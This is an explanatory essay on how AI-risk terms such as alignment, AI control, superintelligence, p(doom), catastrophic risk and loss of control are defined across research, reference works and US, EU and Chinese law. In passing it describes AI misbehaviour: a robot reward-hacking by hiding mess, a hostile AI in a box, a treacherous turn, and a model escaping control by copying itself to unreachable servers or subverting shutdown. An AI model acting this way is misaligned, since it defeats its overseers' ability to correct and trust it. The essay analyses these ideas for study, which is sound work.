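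*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, went further in the same direction. They wrote about "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and argued that researchers could discuss these productively without bringing in extreme scenarios. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
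- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check every decision, but the robot should still treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

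Researchers have cited this paper thousands of times. "Reward hacking" describes much the same failure as "perverse instantiation", but it probably became the more common term because it refers to something engineers could already observe in a video game and try to reduce.

### What "alignment" came to mean

Russell and MIRI soon found that they meant different things by "alignment". MIRI preferred "AI alignment" to "value alignment" because it didn't want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. It used the term broadly enough to include confining the machine or limiting its abilities, provided that the outcome was good. MIRI also changed whose interests an aligned machine should serve. In December 2014 its research agenda described an aligned system as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals, in line with "human interests". By July 2016 MIRI was using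 "aligned" as short for "aligned with the interests of the operators", who could be a handful of people.

Russell thought the problem lay in what a machine was trying to achieve. In another piece for Edge, he suggested that a household robot could learn its owner's preferences by watching. It might see the owner make coffee each morning and conclude that the owner values coffee. The robot would learn to help the owner get what they value, rather than to want coffee for itself.

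One objection to "value alignment", which Russell had already anticipated, is that people's values differ, so no machine can match everyone's. A commenter in *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* argued that human beings are not provably aligned with one another either. In a set of slides, Russell lists among the difficulties that people are irrational and that values vary between individuals and cultures. He later said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he knew of nobody in the field who believed there was one universal set of values to put into a machine. The objection is therefore a better argument against the name than against his proposal. Russell moved away from the name, and the subtitle of his 2019 book refers to "the problem of control".

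*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gave a much narrower definition, now called "intent alignment". It says an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". If the AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, it is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. Teaching it more about fruit would make it a better assistant but would not make it more aligned.

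Christiano had earlier called his subject "the AI control problem", following Bostrom, and changed the name after some people expressed concern about it. He also noted that the two terms differ in meaning, since a very secure box could help with the control problem but not with alignment, because the AI inside would still have the wrong aims. He admitted that the new definition was "extremely imprecise", since it isn't clear what it means for a machine to try to do something. People can't simply infer what a machine is trying to do from how it was trained, just as evolution selected humans for reproducing, but most people don't spend their days trying to reproduce.

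The everyday sense of "alignment" came from chatbots. Early language models continued whatever text a user typed, which was often not what the user wanted. To fix this, developers asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored highly. In a 2022 paper co-written by Christiano, OpenAI described this as "aligning" the model with its users. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. "Alignment" became the name of a stage in product development that companies could hire a team to do.

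Three cases show how far apart the four senses are.

| Sense | It buys apples by mistake for someone who prefers oranges | It is hostile but does useful work in a secure box | It competently helps its user commit fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alignment (MIRI's broad sense) | A minor failure | A success, if the box holds | A failure |
| Value alignment (Russell) | Incomplete, since it has more to learn | Not aligned | Not aligned, if other people's preferences count |
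| Intent alignment (Christiano) | Aligned | Not aligned | Aligned with that user |
| Chatbot training | A fault to reduce in the next version | Looks aligned if its answers are good | A failure, because it should have refused |

The case of a hostile machine is the most disputed. Supporters of the broad sense of "alignment" say that people ultimately need a good outcome, and that a narrower term could lead researchers to ignore a method that works. Critics find it absurd to call a machine aligned if it would murder everyone when it could get away with it. Chatbot training raises a related difficulty. People can rate an answer without knowing why the machine gave it, so a company that announces its new model is "better aligned" may mean only that people liked its answers more.

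The word "control" has come back into use for the methods that Christiano left out. Since 2023, the non-profit Redwood Research and others have used "AI control" for precautions that should work even if a model is trying to defeat them, such as having a weaker but trusted model check its work. The page *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* notes that some people use "AI control" for every method of preventing dangerous behaviour and keep "alignment" for giving an AI the right values.

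### Into the textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Russell and Peter Norvig, has introduced students to the subject since 1995. The third edition, from 2009, mentions Yudkowsky and Omohundro and discusses how to design a Friendly AI, so this vocabulary had reached university courses five years before Bostrom's book. The discussion appeared near the end, though, in a chapter on philosophy and ethics that a busy lecturer could easily skip.

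The fourth edition, from 2020, moves the subject to the first chapter. It defines the value alignment problem as getting the objective we give a machine to agree with our true preferences. It also questions the approach of earlier editions, in which a designer supplies a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. The chapter also introduces AGI and artificial superintelligence. The textbook is a clear case of documented influence, but not an independent endorsement of "value alignment", because the man who had promoted the term co-wrote the book.

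### The letters of 2023

Through most of the 2010s, these terms circulated mainly among people interested in AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave a wider public a reason to learn them. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" mostly avoided specialist terms. It referred to "human-competitive intelligence" and "nonhuman minds", and asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization". "Aligned" appeared as one of eight adjectives for what AI systems should become, between "robust" and "trustworthy". The letter also mentioned propaganda and job losses, so people could sign it for quite different reasons, and reporters who described it as a warning about extinction gave only one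 of them.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter statement on May 30, 2023. It has 22 words and calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

The center said in its introduction that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks from AI, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. "Extinction" served this purpose better than "existential" because it needed no definition, and signatories could not later say they had been thinking of biased software or unemployment.

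DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* observed that the signatories of the brief statement did not say what the risks were, how severe they thought them, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign the same statement as someone who put it at one in two. The Center for AI Safety itself did not keep strictly to the word "extinction". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens "humanity's future", which could mean something much less final than extinction.

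The statement's influence on news coverage is easy to document because headlines such as DW's repeated its phrase. The pause letter's effect on public vocabulary is harder to separate from ChatGPT's, since ChatGPT already had an enormous audience when the letter appeared.

### "p(doom)" and "doomer"

In probability theory, P(*A*) is the probability of an event *A*. "p(doom)" applies this notation to a word with no exact meaning, and it began as something of an in-joke. In December 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times traced the term to Tim Tyler, a programmer who had used it on LessWrong in 2009. Tyler told Roose he had wanted to talk about the probability of doom without being too specific about the time scale or what "doom" meant. Yudkowsky helped popularise the term but was not sure who had used it first.

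That vagueness was convenient in conversation, but it became a problem once journalists began to collect and compare people's numbers. In April 2023 Christiano published several estimates of his own to show why. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future by then. A reporter could truthfully have given any of these figures as his p(doom).

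In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone who expected civilisation to collapse when oil ran short, and around 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a gloomy young man with a cigarette. People who wanted faster AI development then applied it to those who warned of catastrophe from AI. The term reached a wide audience in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. The Economist described the episode as part of a split between "doomers" and "boomers".

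The label "doomer" describes some people poorly. The doomers of the 2000s mostly thought collapse was coming whatever anyone did, whereas many people called doomers today are campaigning for laws and treaties because they think disaster is avoidable. The label also groups someone whose p(doom) is 10 percent with someone whose p(doom) is 95 percent, although the first expects things to turn out all right.

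## How do dictionaries, encyclopedias and glossaries define the terms?

Dictionary editors try to record how people generally use a word. Encyclopedia editors have to decide what an article will cover, and members of a specialist community often write a glossary to settle what they themselves mean. Some differences between their definitions are therefore to be expected, but the definitions of "superintelligence" differ so much that a machine could meet one and fall far short of another.

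### "Superintelligence" and the single measure

Merriam-Webster's definition requires a superintelligence to surpass humans either in overall intelligence or in "some particular measure of intelligence". Memory span is one such measure, so on a literal reading, a program that could only recall strings of digits would qualify if it did so better than people. The definition also sets no margin, so a slight advantage would be enough. Bostrom deliberately excludes narrow programs from his definition.

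The entry illustrates this sense with a sentence from Bostrom that describes a speed superintelligence as able to do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A system that can do all this is already general, even if it seems superior only in speed, so the sentence doesn't illustrate the loose half of the definition.

Merriam-Webster dates the word's first known use to around 1822 and lists it under the same sense. According to Nerlich, that use referred to God, so the definition has to cover both God and the digit-recalling program.

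Both general dictionaries also apply "superintelligence" to people. Merriam-Webster's second sense is an extraordinarily high degree of intelligence, and its example is about teenagers who have "an emotional superintelligence". Dictionary.com includes "an unusually high level of human intelligence" and quotes a novel called *The Smartest Kid in the Universe*. For non-human entities, Dictionary.com's definition requires only a higher level of intelligence than humans have.

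Cambridge Dictionary's blog post *New words* (March 2025) covers only "artificial superintelligence". The other works in the table are Wikipedia, a general entry from EBSCO (which supplies reference material to libraries), and the wikis of two specialist websites, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum.

| Work | Whom it must surpass | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster | "humans" | Any margin | Overall intelligence, or one measure of it |
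| Dictionary.com | "humans" | Any margin | Not stated |
| Cambridge Dictionary | "any human" | "much" | Not stated, but it must think and act independently |
| EBSCO | "the most intelligent humans" | "far" | "cognitive abilities" |
| Wikipedia, opening sentence | "the most gifted human minds" | "far" | Not stated |
| EA Forum | "any human" | "vastly" | "all relevant domains" |
| Alignment Forum | "the best human brains" | "much" | "practically every field" |

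Merriam-Webster is the only one that explicitly counts a single measure as enough. The two specialist wikis require breadth, as does Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Wikipedia quotes in its second sentence. The EA Forum's "all relevant domains" is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all", which allows a few exceptions, but how strict it is depends largely on who decides which domains are relevant.

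Most of the general works don't specify how broad a superintelligence's abilities must be. Their definitions make sense if intelligence is a single quantity, like height, because "more intelligent than any human" then needs no list of domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, that nobody can add up uneven abilities without arbitrary choices, is therefore a stronger objection to these definitions than to Bostrom's. An AI that outdoes every mathematician but has poor social judgement is a superintelligence under Merriam-Webster's definition and probably not under the EA Forum's, while Dictionary.com's definition is too vague to classify it.

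In Cambridge's definition, an artificial superintelligence can "think, act, learn etc. independently", a condition that Bostrom's definition doesn't include. A machine that could answer any scientific question better than any person, but did nothing until asked, could meet Bostrom's definition, while a strict reading of Cambridge's might exclude it. The difference matters in the debate about risk because some people hope to keep very capable systems safe by not letting them act on their own.

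The definitions also differ on whether a superintelligence has to be a machine. EBSCO calls it a form of AI. The EA Forum's entry allows, as Bostrom did, for a biological one, created by genetic engineering or some other modification of human beings.

Usage can be stricter than dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster's automatically collected recent examples include a 2025 CNN wire story that uses the word for a hypothetical stage when AI "becomes smarter than all humans at all knowledge work". The dictionary's own definition describes an entity that need only surpass people by one measure, which is a far lower standard.

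### Outcomes short of extinction

Encyclopedias and specialist wikis agree more closely on existential risk. All the definitions compared here include at least one outcome that people survive, but they differ on whether that outcome has to be permanent.

| Work | What it includes besides extinction | Does it have to be permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, on global catastrophic risk | Drastic curtailment of humanity's existence or potential | Yes |
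| Wikipedia, on existential risk studies | "a severe limitation" of potential | Not stated |
| Wikipedia, on existential risk from AI | "another irreversible global catastrophe" | Yes |
| EBSCO | Societal breakdown | Not stated |
| Alignment Forum | Global totalitarianism | Yes |

EBSCO's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* gives the loosest definition of existential risk. It covers harms "ranging from societal breakdown to extinction", so it would seem to include a fifty-year collapse followed by full recovery, which in Bostrom's terms would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. EBSCO also treats AGI as "an autonomous AI that surpasses human intelligence", which would be a superintelligence under Dictionary.com's definition. A student who used both works could easily conclude that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

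Wikipedia's article on global catastrophic risk opens by giving "doomsday scenario" as another name for it. The definition that follows requires only damage to human well-being on a global scale, which is much less severe than the end of the world that "doomsday" suggests. The article also calls the risk "a hypothetical event", although a risk is the possibility of an event.

Reference works define disempowerment less well than extinction. Wikipedia's article on superintelligence links the words "permanent disempowerment" to the article on totalitarianism. That link suits a dictatorship run by a person or a machine, but not the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which does not require a regime.

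### How Wikipedia's article changed

In May 2023, Wikipedia's article on the AI debate was titled "Existential risk from artificial general intelligence". By October 2026, editors had changed the title to "Existential risk from artificial intelligence" and rewritten the opening sentence and several definitions further down.

| | May 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the title | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
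| AI in the opening sentence | AGI | Artificial superintelligence |
| What progress does | "could result in" catastrophe | "will lead to" catastrophe |
| Catastrophe other than extinction | "unrecoverable" | "irreversible" |
| Self-improvement | A program rewrites its own algorithms | Anyone uses AI to design more capable AI |
| Alignment | Steering AI towards people's intended goals, preferences or ethical principles | Reliably assigning objectives, preferences or ethical principles to AI |

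The opening sentence became narrower even though the title became broader. Wikipedia defines AGI as AI that "matches or surpasses" human capabilities across most or all cognitive tasks, so the old opening sentence already covered superintelligence as one kind of AGI. The new sentence leaves out roughly human-level AI.

The new title fits the article's contents better because some of the dangers it covers don't require AGI. These include terrorists using AI to make a virus, governments using it for surveillance and indoctrination, and dangerous capabilities that may appear in weaker, more specialised systems before superintelligence exists. The new opening sentence fits these passages less well than the old one did, although "progress toward" superintelligence allows for harm before superintelligence is reached.

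Contributors to a wiki run by effective altruists faced a similar choice when they named an entry. One was inclined to use "artificial general intelligence" because people already knew the term, but worried that it implied AI has to be general to be dangerous. Critch and Krueger's "prepotent AI" described the danger better, but hardly anyone used it. Another possibility was "existential risk from AI", but it would leave out risks from AI that were not existential. Wikipedia's article uses that title and has the same problem to some extent.

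The article's change from "could" to "will" probably matters more than its change from AGI to superintelligence. In 2023 it described the hypothesis that progress in AGI *could* end in catastrophe, which anyone who gives that outcome a serious chance accepts. In 2026 the hypothesis is that progress toward superintelligence *will* end in catastrophe, which is a forecast. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. That estimate commits him to the 2023 hypothesis but not the 2026 one, so a reader who took the new wording literally would count him as a sceptic.

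"Irreversible" is slightly worse than "unrecoverable" for a related reason. A billion deaths are irreversible, but humanity could recover from them.

The definition of self-improvement has moved furthest. The 2023 article described a program that doubles its speed or capabilities in six months. Its successor does a similar chunk of work in three months, the next in six weeks, and so on. The total time is

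6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

so the series packs an unlimited number of generations into one year. No real process could do that, but it shows what "explosion" meant. The result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, a program twice as fast would need the same six months every time. Capability would still grow very quickly, by a factor of four a year, but the intervals would never shrink.

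By 2026 Wikipedia defined recursive self-improvement as the practice of using AI to design more capable AI systems, perhaps starting with a language model that speeds up a company's programmers. This is already happening. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its employees were writing eight times as much code as in 2024 with help from its model Claude, though it thought they had sped up by less than that. Under the new definition, a person can say that recursive self-improvement has begun without claiming that anything like the twelve-month series is under way, so two people can use the term for quite different speeds of improvement.

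The 2023 article also used "treacherous turn" in two ways. In one passage it meant a malfunctioning superintelligence foreseeing an attempt to switch it off and outwitting the people trying, which a machine could do without ever having pretended to be safe. Elsewhere it had Bostrom's meaning, in which AI seems safer as it gets smarter until it turns on people.

The older wording at least defined alignment in terms of the goals that people intend. The newer wording requires only that someone can reliably give an AI its objectives. That is closer to a general engineering skill, which anyone could use, including a tyrant.

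Two Wikipedia articles also report the same survey result differently. One says that researchers in 2022 gave even odds of AGI by 2061, while the other gives those odds for high-level machine intelligence, which is what the survey asked about. High-level machine intelligence is a very demanding standard, whereas many people think existing systems have nearly met the standard for AGI.

### The same few authors

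Many of these definitions draw on Bostrom's work. Merriam-Webster illustrates its entry with his words. The Alignment Forum's entry, last updated in December 2024, gives his 1997 definition as its own, ten years after he published a different one. The EA Forum's entry lists speed, collective and quality superintelligence, the three forms in his book. The AI Impacts glossary also draws on the book, and Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI cites it fifteen times.

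The agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When several reference works draw on one philosopher, their agreement reflects his influence and doesn't show that each group of editors examined how people use the word and reached the same conclusion. An entry can also be the work of only a few people. According to the EA Forum's revision list, three editors produced all ten versions of its superintelligence entry between December 2020 and July 2022, and one of them added most of the text in a single edit.

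Wikipedia's article on existential risk quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the performance "of [all] humans". Bostrom's wording left open whether a superintelligence has to outperform typical people or everybody, but the editors' bracketed "all" requires it to outperform everybody. Wikipedia's article on superintelligence quotes the same sentence without the addition. The 2023 version of the existential risk article gave three definitions of its own, requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains, in "all domains of interest" and in "practically every relevant field".

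Wikipedia's article gives Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk word for word, but cites a 2018 Guardian news story about climate change as a security risk to Australia. Bostrom's paper is listed one footnote earlier. A reader who followed only the footnote at the definition could reasonably think that Australian politicians or journalists had arrived at the wording independently.

Bostrom introduced "existential risk" as a technical term, so an editor who wants to know what it was meant to cover is right to consult his definition. "Superintelligence", however, had been an English word for more than 150 years before he defined it, and a dictionary that adopted only his definition would misreport how everyone else uses it. Merriam-Webster's definition is looser than the specialist ones, but it may describe general usage more accurately.

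Cambridge Dictionary instead takes its example from TechTarget, a technology publisher. The quoted passage first describes powers beyond those of humans across "a comprehensive range" of fields, but two sentences later it requires only very high performance at "a range of tasks". A system good at a dozen tasks might meet the second description but not the first.

The 2023 Wikipedia article's definition of AI safety, "the study of building safe AI systems", is more plainly circular. It helps only readers who already know what "safe" covers, which is what people dispute. The Alignment Forum's entry includes too much. Alongside its definition of superintelligence, it states that such a being would probably be impossible for humanity to control. That may be true, but it is a conclusion that needs an argument, and a newcomer could mistake it for part of the word's meaning.

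### Definitions for one report only

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 report on priorities for AI safety research, includes a table of definitions with a disclaimer that they apply only within that report. The definitions are therefore stipulative and are not meant to describe how researchers use the words elsewhere.

A disclaimer like this lets people sign a joint text without giving up their own definitions. Someone who thinks alignment concerns only what an AI is trying to do can work with someone who thinks it also covers confining the AI in a secure box, provided both know how the text uses the word. Joint documents often carry such disclaimers, so this one doesn't prove that the signatories disagreed about the terms. But their agreement on research priorities isn't evidence that they agreed about the terms either. Anyone who quotes the table as the field's settled definitions is claiming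 more for it than its authors did.

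## Which terms do laws and official reports use?

Laws and official reports about AI rarely use the phrase "existential risk". Officials usually write "catastrophic risk", "systemic risk" or "loss of control", and define the term in each document. Companies have to be able to comply with a law and courts have to be able to apply it, which would be hard if the law defined the risk as "the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential".

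US law contains one definition of "existential risk". The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, defines it as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which also include a permanent dictatorship. The act requires federal agencies to assess threats such as pandemics, asteroids and emerging technologies, but places no duties on AI companies.

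Some later bills use "existential risk" without defining it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) would have the Department of Energy assess whether AI systems could "pose existential risks to humanity". The missing definition matters little there, because the result would be a report to Congress. It matters more in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to stop the building of data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026). The bill's findings refer only to "catastrophic consequences", but an EA Forum post about it quotes a clause restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from "AI safety concerns and existential risks". Officials would have to decide which countries had such laws, and therefore which risks the clause covered.

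### "Frontier AI" and "catastrophic harm"

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration about "frontier AI". They used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and for some narrow systems with dangerous abilities.

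"Frontier" compares a model with other models rather than with people, so governments could agree to study frontier AI without predicting AGI, let alone superintelligence. The drawback is that the standard changes as models improve. If "of the day" means November 2023, a great many models now qualify, including some that people can run on their own computers, but only a few do if it means the day someone reads the declaration.

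The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, but did not specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. Governments worried about extinction and governments worried about attacks on hospitals could therefore both sign it.

Laws in California and New York have since defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which its developer can count. The White House's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites companies to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" before its wider release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order does not define the term. It gave agencies 60 days to do so and told them to develop a process for judging models by their cyber capabilities. That process is classified, so the public cannot use it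 to check a model.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has the most detailed definition of catastrophic risk in American AI law. An analysis for the California State Assembly sets out its parts. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will play a material part in either of two harms:

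- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured
- property damage or losses of more than $1 billion

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
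3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The third item is the closest the definition comes to the classic scenario of a machine that escapes, but evading control does not by itself count as a catastrophic risk. If a model copied itself to servers its developer could not reach and stayed there for years, the definition would apply only if there were a foreseeable risk of 51 casualties or a billion dollars in lost property.

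The second item does not cover a cyberattack in which a criminal gang directs a model through each stage, however much the attack costs, because humans are overseeing the model. The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity by the federal government.

Most of the law's requirements apply before any disaster. As *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains, large developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They use the law's definition of catastrophic risk to decide what to test for. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law focuses on catastrophic risks rather than more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The term "catastrophic" therefore excludes everyday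 harms, but it covers both a bad industrial accident and human extinction.

The numbers were negotiated. An earlier Assembly analysis, also from 2025, describes a version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 people. That version counted damage to "rights in money or property", whereas the final law counts damage to, or loss of, property. The change could matter if a cyberattack cost shops two billion dollars in sales without destroying anything.

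New York's original RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) used a different term, "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and adopted California's definition. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a suggestion that the shared approach could be the "bones" of a later federal law. If so, the national definition of "catastrophic" could rest on a number that California legislators halved within a few months.

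### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) uses the term "systemic risk", which European legislators borrowed from banking, where it means the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely as other companies build on the model.

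This definition does not specify a number of deaths or require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that slightly worsened the medical decisions of 200 million people could therefore pose a systemic risk in Europe without posing a catastrophic risk in California. The act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

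"Significant impact" is vague, so the EU's code of practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning AI that makes serious cyberattacks easier
- harmful manipulation, such as steering people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

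Three of these resemble items in SB 53, but harmful manipulation has no counterpart there. The code also describes loss of control differently, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, with no minimum number of casualties. A model hiding on servers that people can't reach would clearly qualify.

"Systemic risk" has a second official meaning. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, uses it for broad social effects. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's examples are effects on the job market and threats to human autonomy. The report lists loss of control separately, under malfunctions. A company that told European regulators it was studying systemic risks would probably mean weapons and cyberattacks, but someone who had read the report might think it meant unemployment.

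### How much control has to be lost?

In the International AI Safety Report, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition does not specify what the systems then do. The 2025 edition noted that some experts took seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others thought such scenarios implausible. It also distinguished active loss of control, in which a system undermines people's attempts to oversee it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system because they trust it or cannot follow what it does. Passive loss of control is similar to gradual disempowerment.

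The phrase "loss of control" has become standard among officials and the researchers who advise them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* devotes a section to "Loss-of-control risk assessment". It succeeds an earlier report whose definitions applied only within that report.

But other official texts use a much lower threshold. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the incidents that New York's act covers, including loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". An incident that injures one person qualifies, even if the developer quickly regains control.

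Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets an even lower threshold. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any one of seven things, including subverting shutdown mechanisms, pursuing goals that the system's designers did not intend, and behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that answers in English when its user has asked for French meets the last of these. Only one of the seven mentions harm to humanity. The bill would have the government collect data on how likely such incidents are, though under a literal reading they would be certain for every existing system.

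Engineers may have good reason to record small failures, since a system that ignores minor instructions might ignore important ones. But comparing figures based on different definitions can be misleading. A thousand loss-of-control scenarios under the bill's definition might not include a single case under the Safety Report's.

### From "safety" to "security"

After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to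 evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The Congressional Research Service describes a similar change across federal policy. It gives alignment with human values as an example of AI safety and protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of AI security. Security usually involves an adversary, whereas a safety problem can arise without anyone intending harm. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta's proposed amendment to a House bill (Latta 2026) used the phrase "covered artificial intelligence security risk" for harms that AI might cause during training or testing as well as after release.

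Official British work on loss of control continued after the renaming. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* names the AI Security Institute as the publisher of the 2026 Safety Report, so the institute still publishes work under the term "safety". The change mainly affected the everyday harms that "safety" had also covered. Critics who object to reserving the word for extinction lost an institution that might have used it to include those harms.

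### Bills that define "artificial superintelligence"

Hawley and Blumenthal were also early in trying to write a definition of superintelligence into federal law. In their bill, "artificial superintelligence" is AI that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, all of three characteristics:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments, towards broad objectives.
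- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

This bill sets a lower capability threshold for superintelligence than Bostrom, who requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. Under the bill, a system need only match people in most domains, which is how many people would define AGI. The third characteristic narrows the term, because a machine far cleverer than all of humanity would not qualify if it could not alter itself. The bill also includes danger in the definition. This would make "superintelligence is dangerous" true by definition, and a developer whose machine met the other criteria could argue that it was safe and therefore not a superintelligence.

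The bill would set up a testing programme and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part. It does not ban superintelligence, but the programme would also propose ways to prevent or manage it if it seemed likely to arise.

A bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026 goes much further. It would ban artificial superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can either match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The summary mentions neither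 autonomy nor self-modification.

Journalists described the same bill as setting a higher threshold. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the ban would cover systems that exceed human cognitive ability or are capable of the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". Under the summary's "match or exceed", the ban covers human-level AI and arguably GPT-6 Astra, which matches people at a broad range of office and technical work. Under "exceeds", OpenAI would have a stronger case that the ban does not cover Astra.

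Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, something language models can already do. These definitions cover much more than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which might surprise many people who favour banning it.

The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, but its use of "disempowerment" is notable because the word was until recently a specialist term. Common Dreams reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the more colourfully named Stop Rogue AI Act the same month, though it proposes only voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

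### Chinese official terms

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so Britain's AI Safety Institute could have kept the same name in Chinese when it became the AI Security Institute. Chinese officials also use *kekong* (可控), "controllable", very often. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

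The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, did not rule out AI one day acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. The second version, from September 2025, added guarding against *shikong* (失控) to its principles. The word literally means "lose control", and drivers also use it when a car skids.

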